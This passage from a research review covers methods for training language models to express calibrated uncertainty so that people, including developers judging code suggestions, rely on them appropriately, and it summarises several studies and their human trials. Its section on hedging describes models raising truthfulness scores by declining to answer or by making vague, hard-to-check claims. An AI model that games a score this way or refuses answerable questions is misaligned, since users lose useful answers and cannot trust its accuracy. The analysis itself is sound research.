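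During training, the reader was a pair of smaller language models trained to imitate a larger model's forecasts. For the final test, the researchers used both a large language model and human crowdworkers as readers, and told them to rely on the text and ignore prior knowledge.

On trivia questions, human readers made significantly better calibrated forecasts with the trained model than with a version of Llama trained only to be factual, and those forecasts were at least as accurate. Simulated readers showed the same pattern. The improvement also carried over to science and biomedical questions, but those tests used only simulated readers.

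These results show that people can extract accurate probabilities from a text when they are told to rely on it. The researchers cite a mathematical result that calibrated forecasts let someone correctly estimate the average loss from each choice. To benefit, readers must then choose the option with the lowest expected loss, which they may not do, especially if they have their own opinions or are in a hurry. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, displays of uncertainty did not make people's decisions more accurate.

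Band and colleagues mention accepting a code completion as an example of the decisions they have in mind, but did not test one.

### Training on decisions that people made

A simulated reader may respond to a text quite differently from a person. With LACIE, the simulated listener accepted 76% of the original Mistral model's right answers but only 55% of the trained model's, while the human workers' acceptance of right answers hardly changed. People responded better than the simulation predicted here, but in other cases they could respond worse.

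*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to base the training on real decisions. Participants judged whether a short text came from a person or an AI. They saw the text with an explanation that listed features to look for but didn't give a verdict.

The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers. When people saw explanations from leading models, they were right only 51.3% of the time, even though such models are good at the task themselves. The explanations tended to point out signs of human authorship whether or not a person had written the text.

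The researchers then trained a small program to predict how people would decide after reading a text and an explanation of it. Given two explanations of the same text, the program ranked the more helpful one higher only 64.1% of the time, counting ties as half. They used its predictions to train Qwen 3.6, rewarding explanations that were predicted to make a correct human decision more likely.

In a new experiment, people who saw the resulting explanations were right 63.8% of the time, 8 to 13 percentage points more often than with the alternatives. One alternative used the same training method with 21,000 decisions made by a language model instead of people, so simulated decisions were a poor substitute for real ones on this task. Training for people's preferences also did worse, which fits the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, where people rated the most misleading version as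 the smoothest to work with.

This result is stronger evidence of better human decisions than the LACIE trial, but Shu and colleagues trained the model to improve what its explanations said, not how confident they sounded. The method also gained 10 points on a second task, identifying a political speaker's party. However, the researchers had to collect human decisions first. For code, they would need thousands of decisions by programmers about both secure and insecure suggestions, which would be much more expensive than asking volunteers about short texts.

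### What has been tested on people and code

| Method | What the training rewards | Test with people | Test on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LACIE | Right answers accepted, wrong ones rejected | Five people, trivia | None |
| Linguistic calibration | Accurate forecasts by a simulated reader | Forecasts on trivia | None |
| RLCR | Right answers and accurate confidence | None | None |
| ConfTuner | Accurate confidence | None | None |
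| DCPO | Right answers and accurate confidence, separately | None | Programming benchmarks |
| Shu and colleagues' method | Correct decisions, predicted from real ones | Large trial, recognizing AI text | None |

No method in the table has been tested on both people and code. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models trained to convey their uncertainty could help users rely on them appropriately, but for developers, the evidence is limited to better calibration scores on programming benchmarks.

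### The cost of too much hedging

Training can reduce overreliance but make an assistant less useful. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested LACIE on TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers rose from 27% to 55%, but the informativeness score fell from 99% to 90%. An answer such as "I don't know" is never false, so it can raise a model's truthfulness score without giving the user any information.

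The acceptance rates from the LACIE trial give a rough estimate of how many correct code suggestions a developer might lose. Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, 80 correct and 20 flawed, and a developer accepts them at the same rates as the five trivia players. With the LACIE model, she would accept about 8 flawed suggestions instead of 15, and about 65 correct ones instead of 67. Losing two correct suggestions to avoid seven flawed ones is clearly worthwhile. But at the simulated listener's rates, she would accept only 44 correct suggestions instead of 61.

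This drawback grows as the assistant improves. If users accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as the trivia players, the LACIE model would lead to more correct decisions only if fewer than about 93% of its answers were right. The exact threshold is uncertain because it depends on a difference of one accepted right answer.

Even without refusing to answer, a model can become less useful by making vaguer claims. In a test on biographies, one of Band and colleagues' models was more accurate than a model trained for factual accuracy. The researchers attribute this to its larger share of imprecise claims, which are easier to get right. A code assistant could replace "this function uses a random salt" with "this function follows common security practices", which is less likely to be wrong but harder for a developer to check.

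Some methods reward a model for declining to answer. Damani and colleagues tested one that gives 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. The best policy is to decline whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. Because that policy is to answer at a 55% chance just as at a 95% chance, the model doesn't learn to tell doubtful answers from reliable ones. The model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, much worse than RLCR's 0.03.

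Declining to answer works especially poorly when most of the code would be right. If an assistant is sure of a login page but not of its password storage, it would be more useful to write the page and say which function needs checking. That requires a separate confidence estimate for each part, but RLCR and ConfTuner train models to give one for the whole answer.

How much doubt a model should express depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Tan and colleagues designed rewards that favour accurate confidence but penalize overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, or the reverse. In their experiments, the trained models tended to err in the intended direction. A company could choose a reward that penalizes overconfidence more heavily for code that stores passwords, and a more neutral one for code that only changes a page's layout, where a mistake is easier to see and does less harm.
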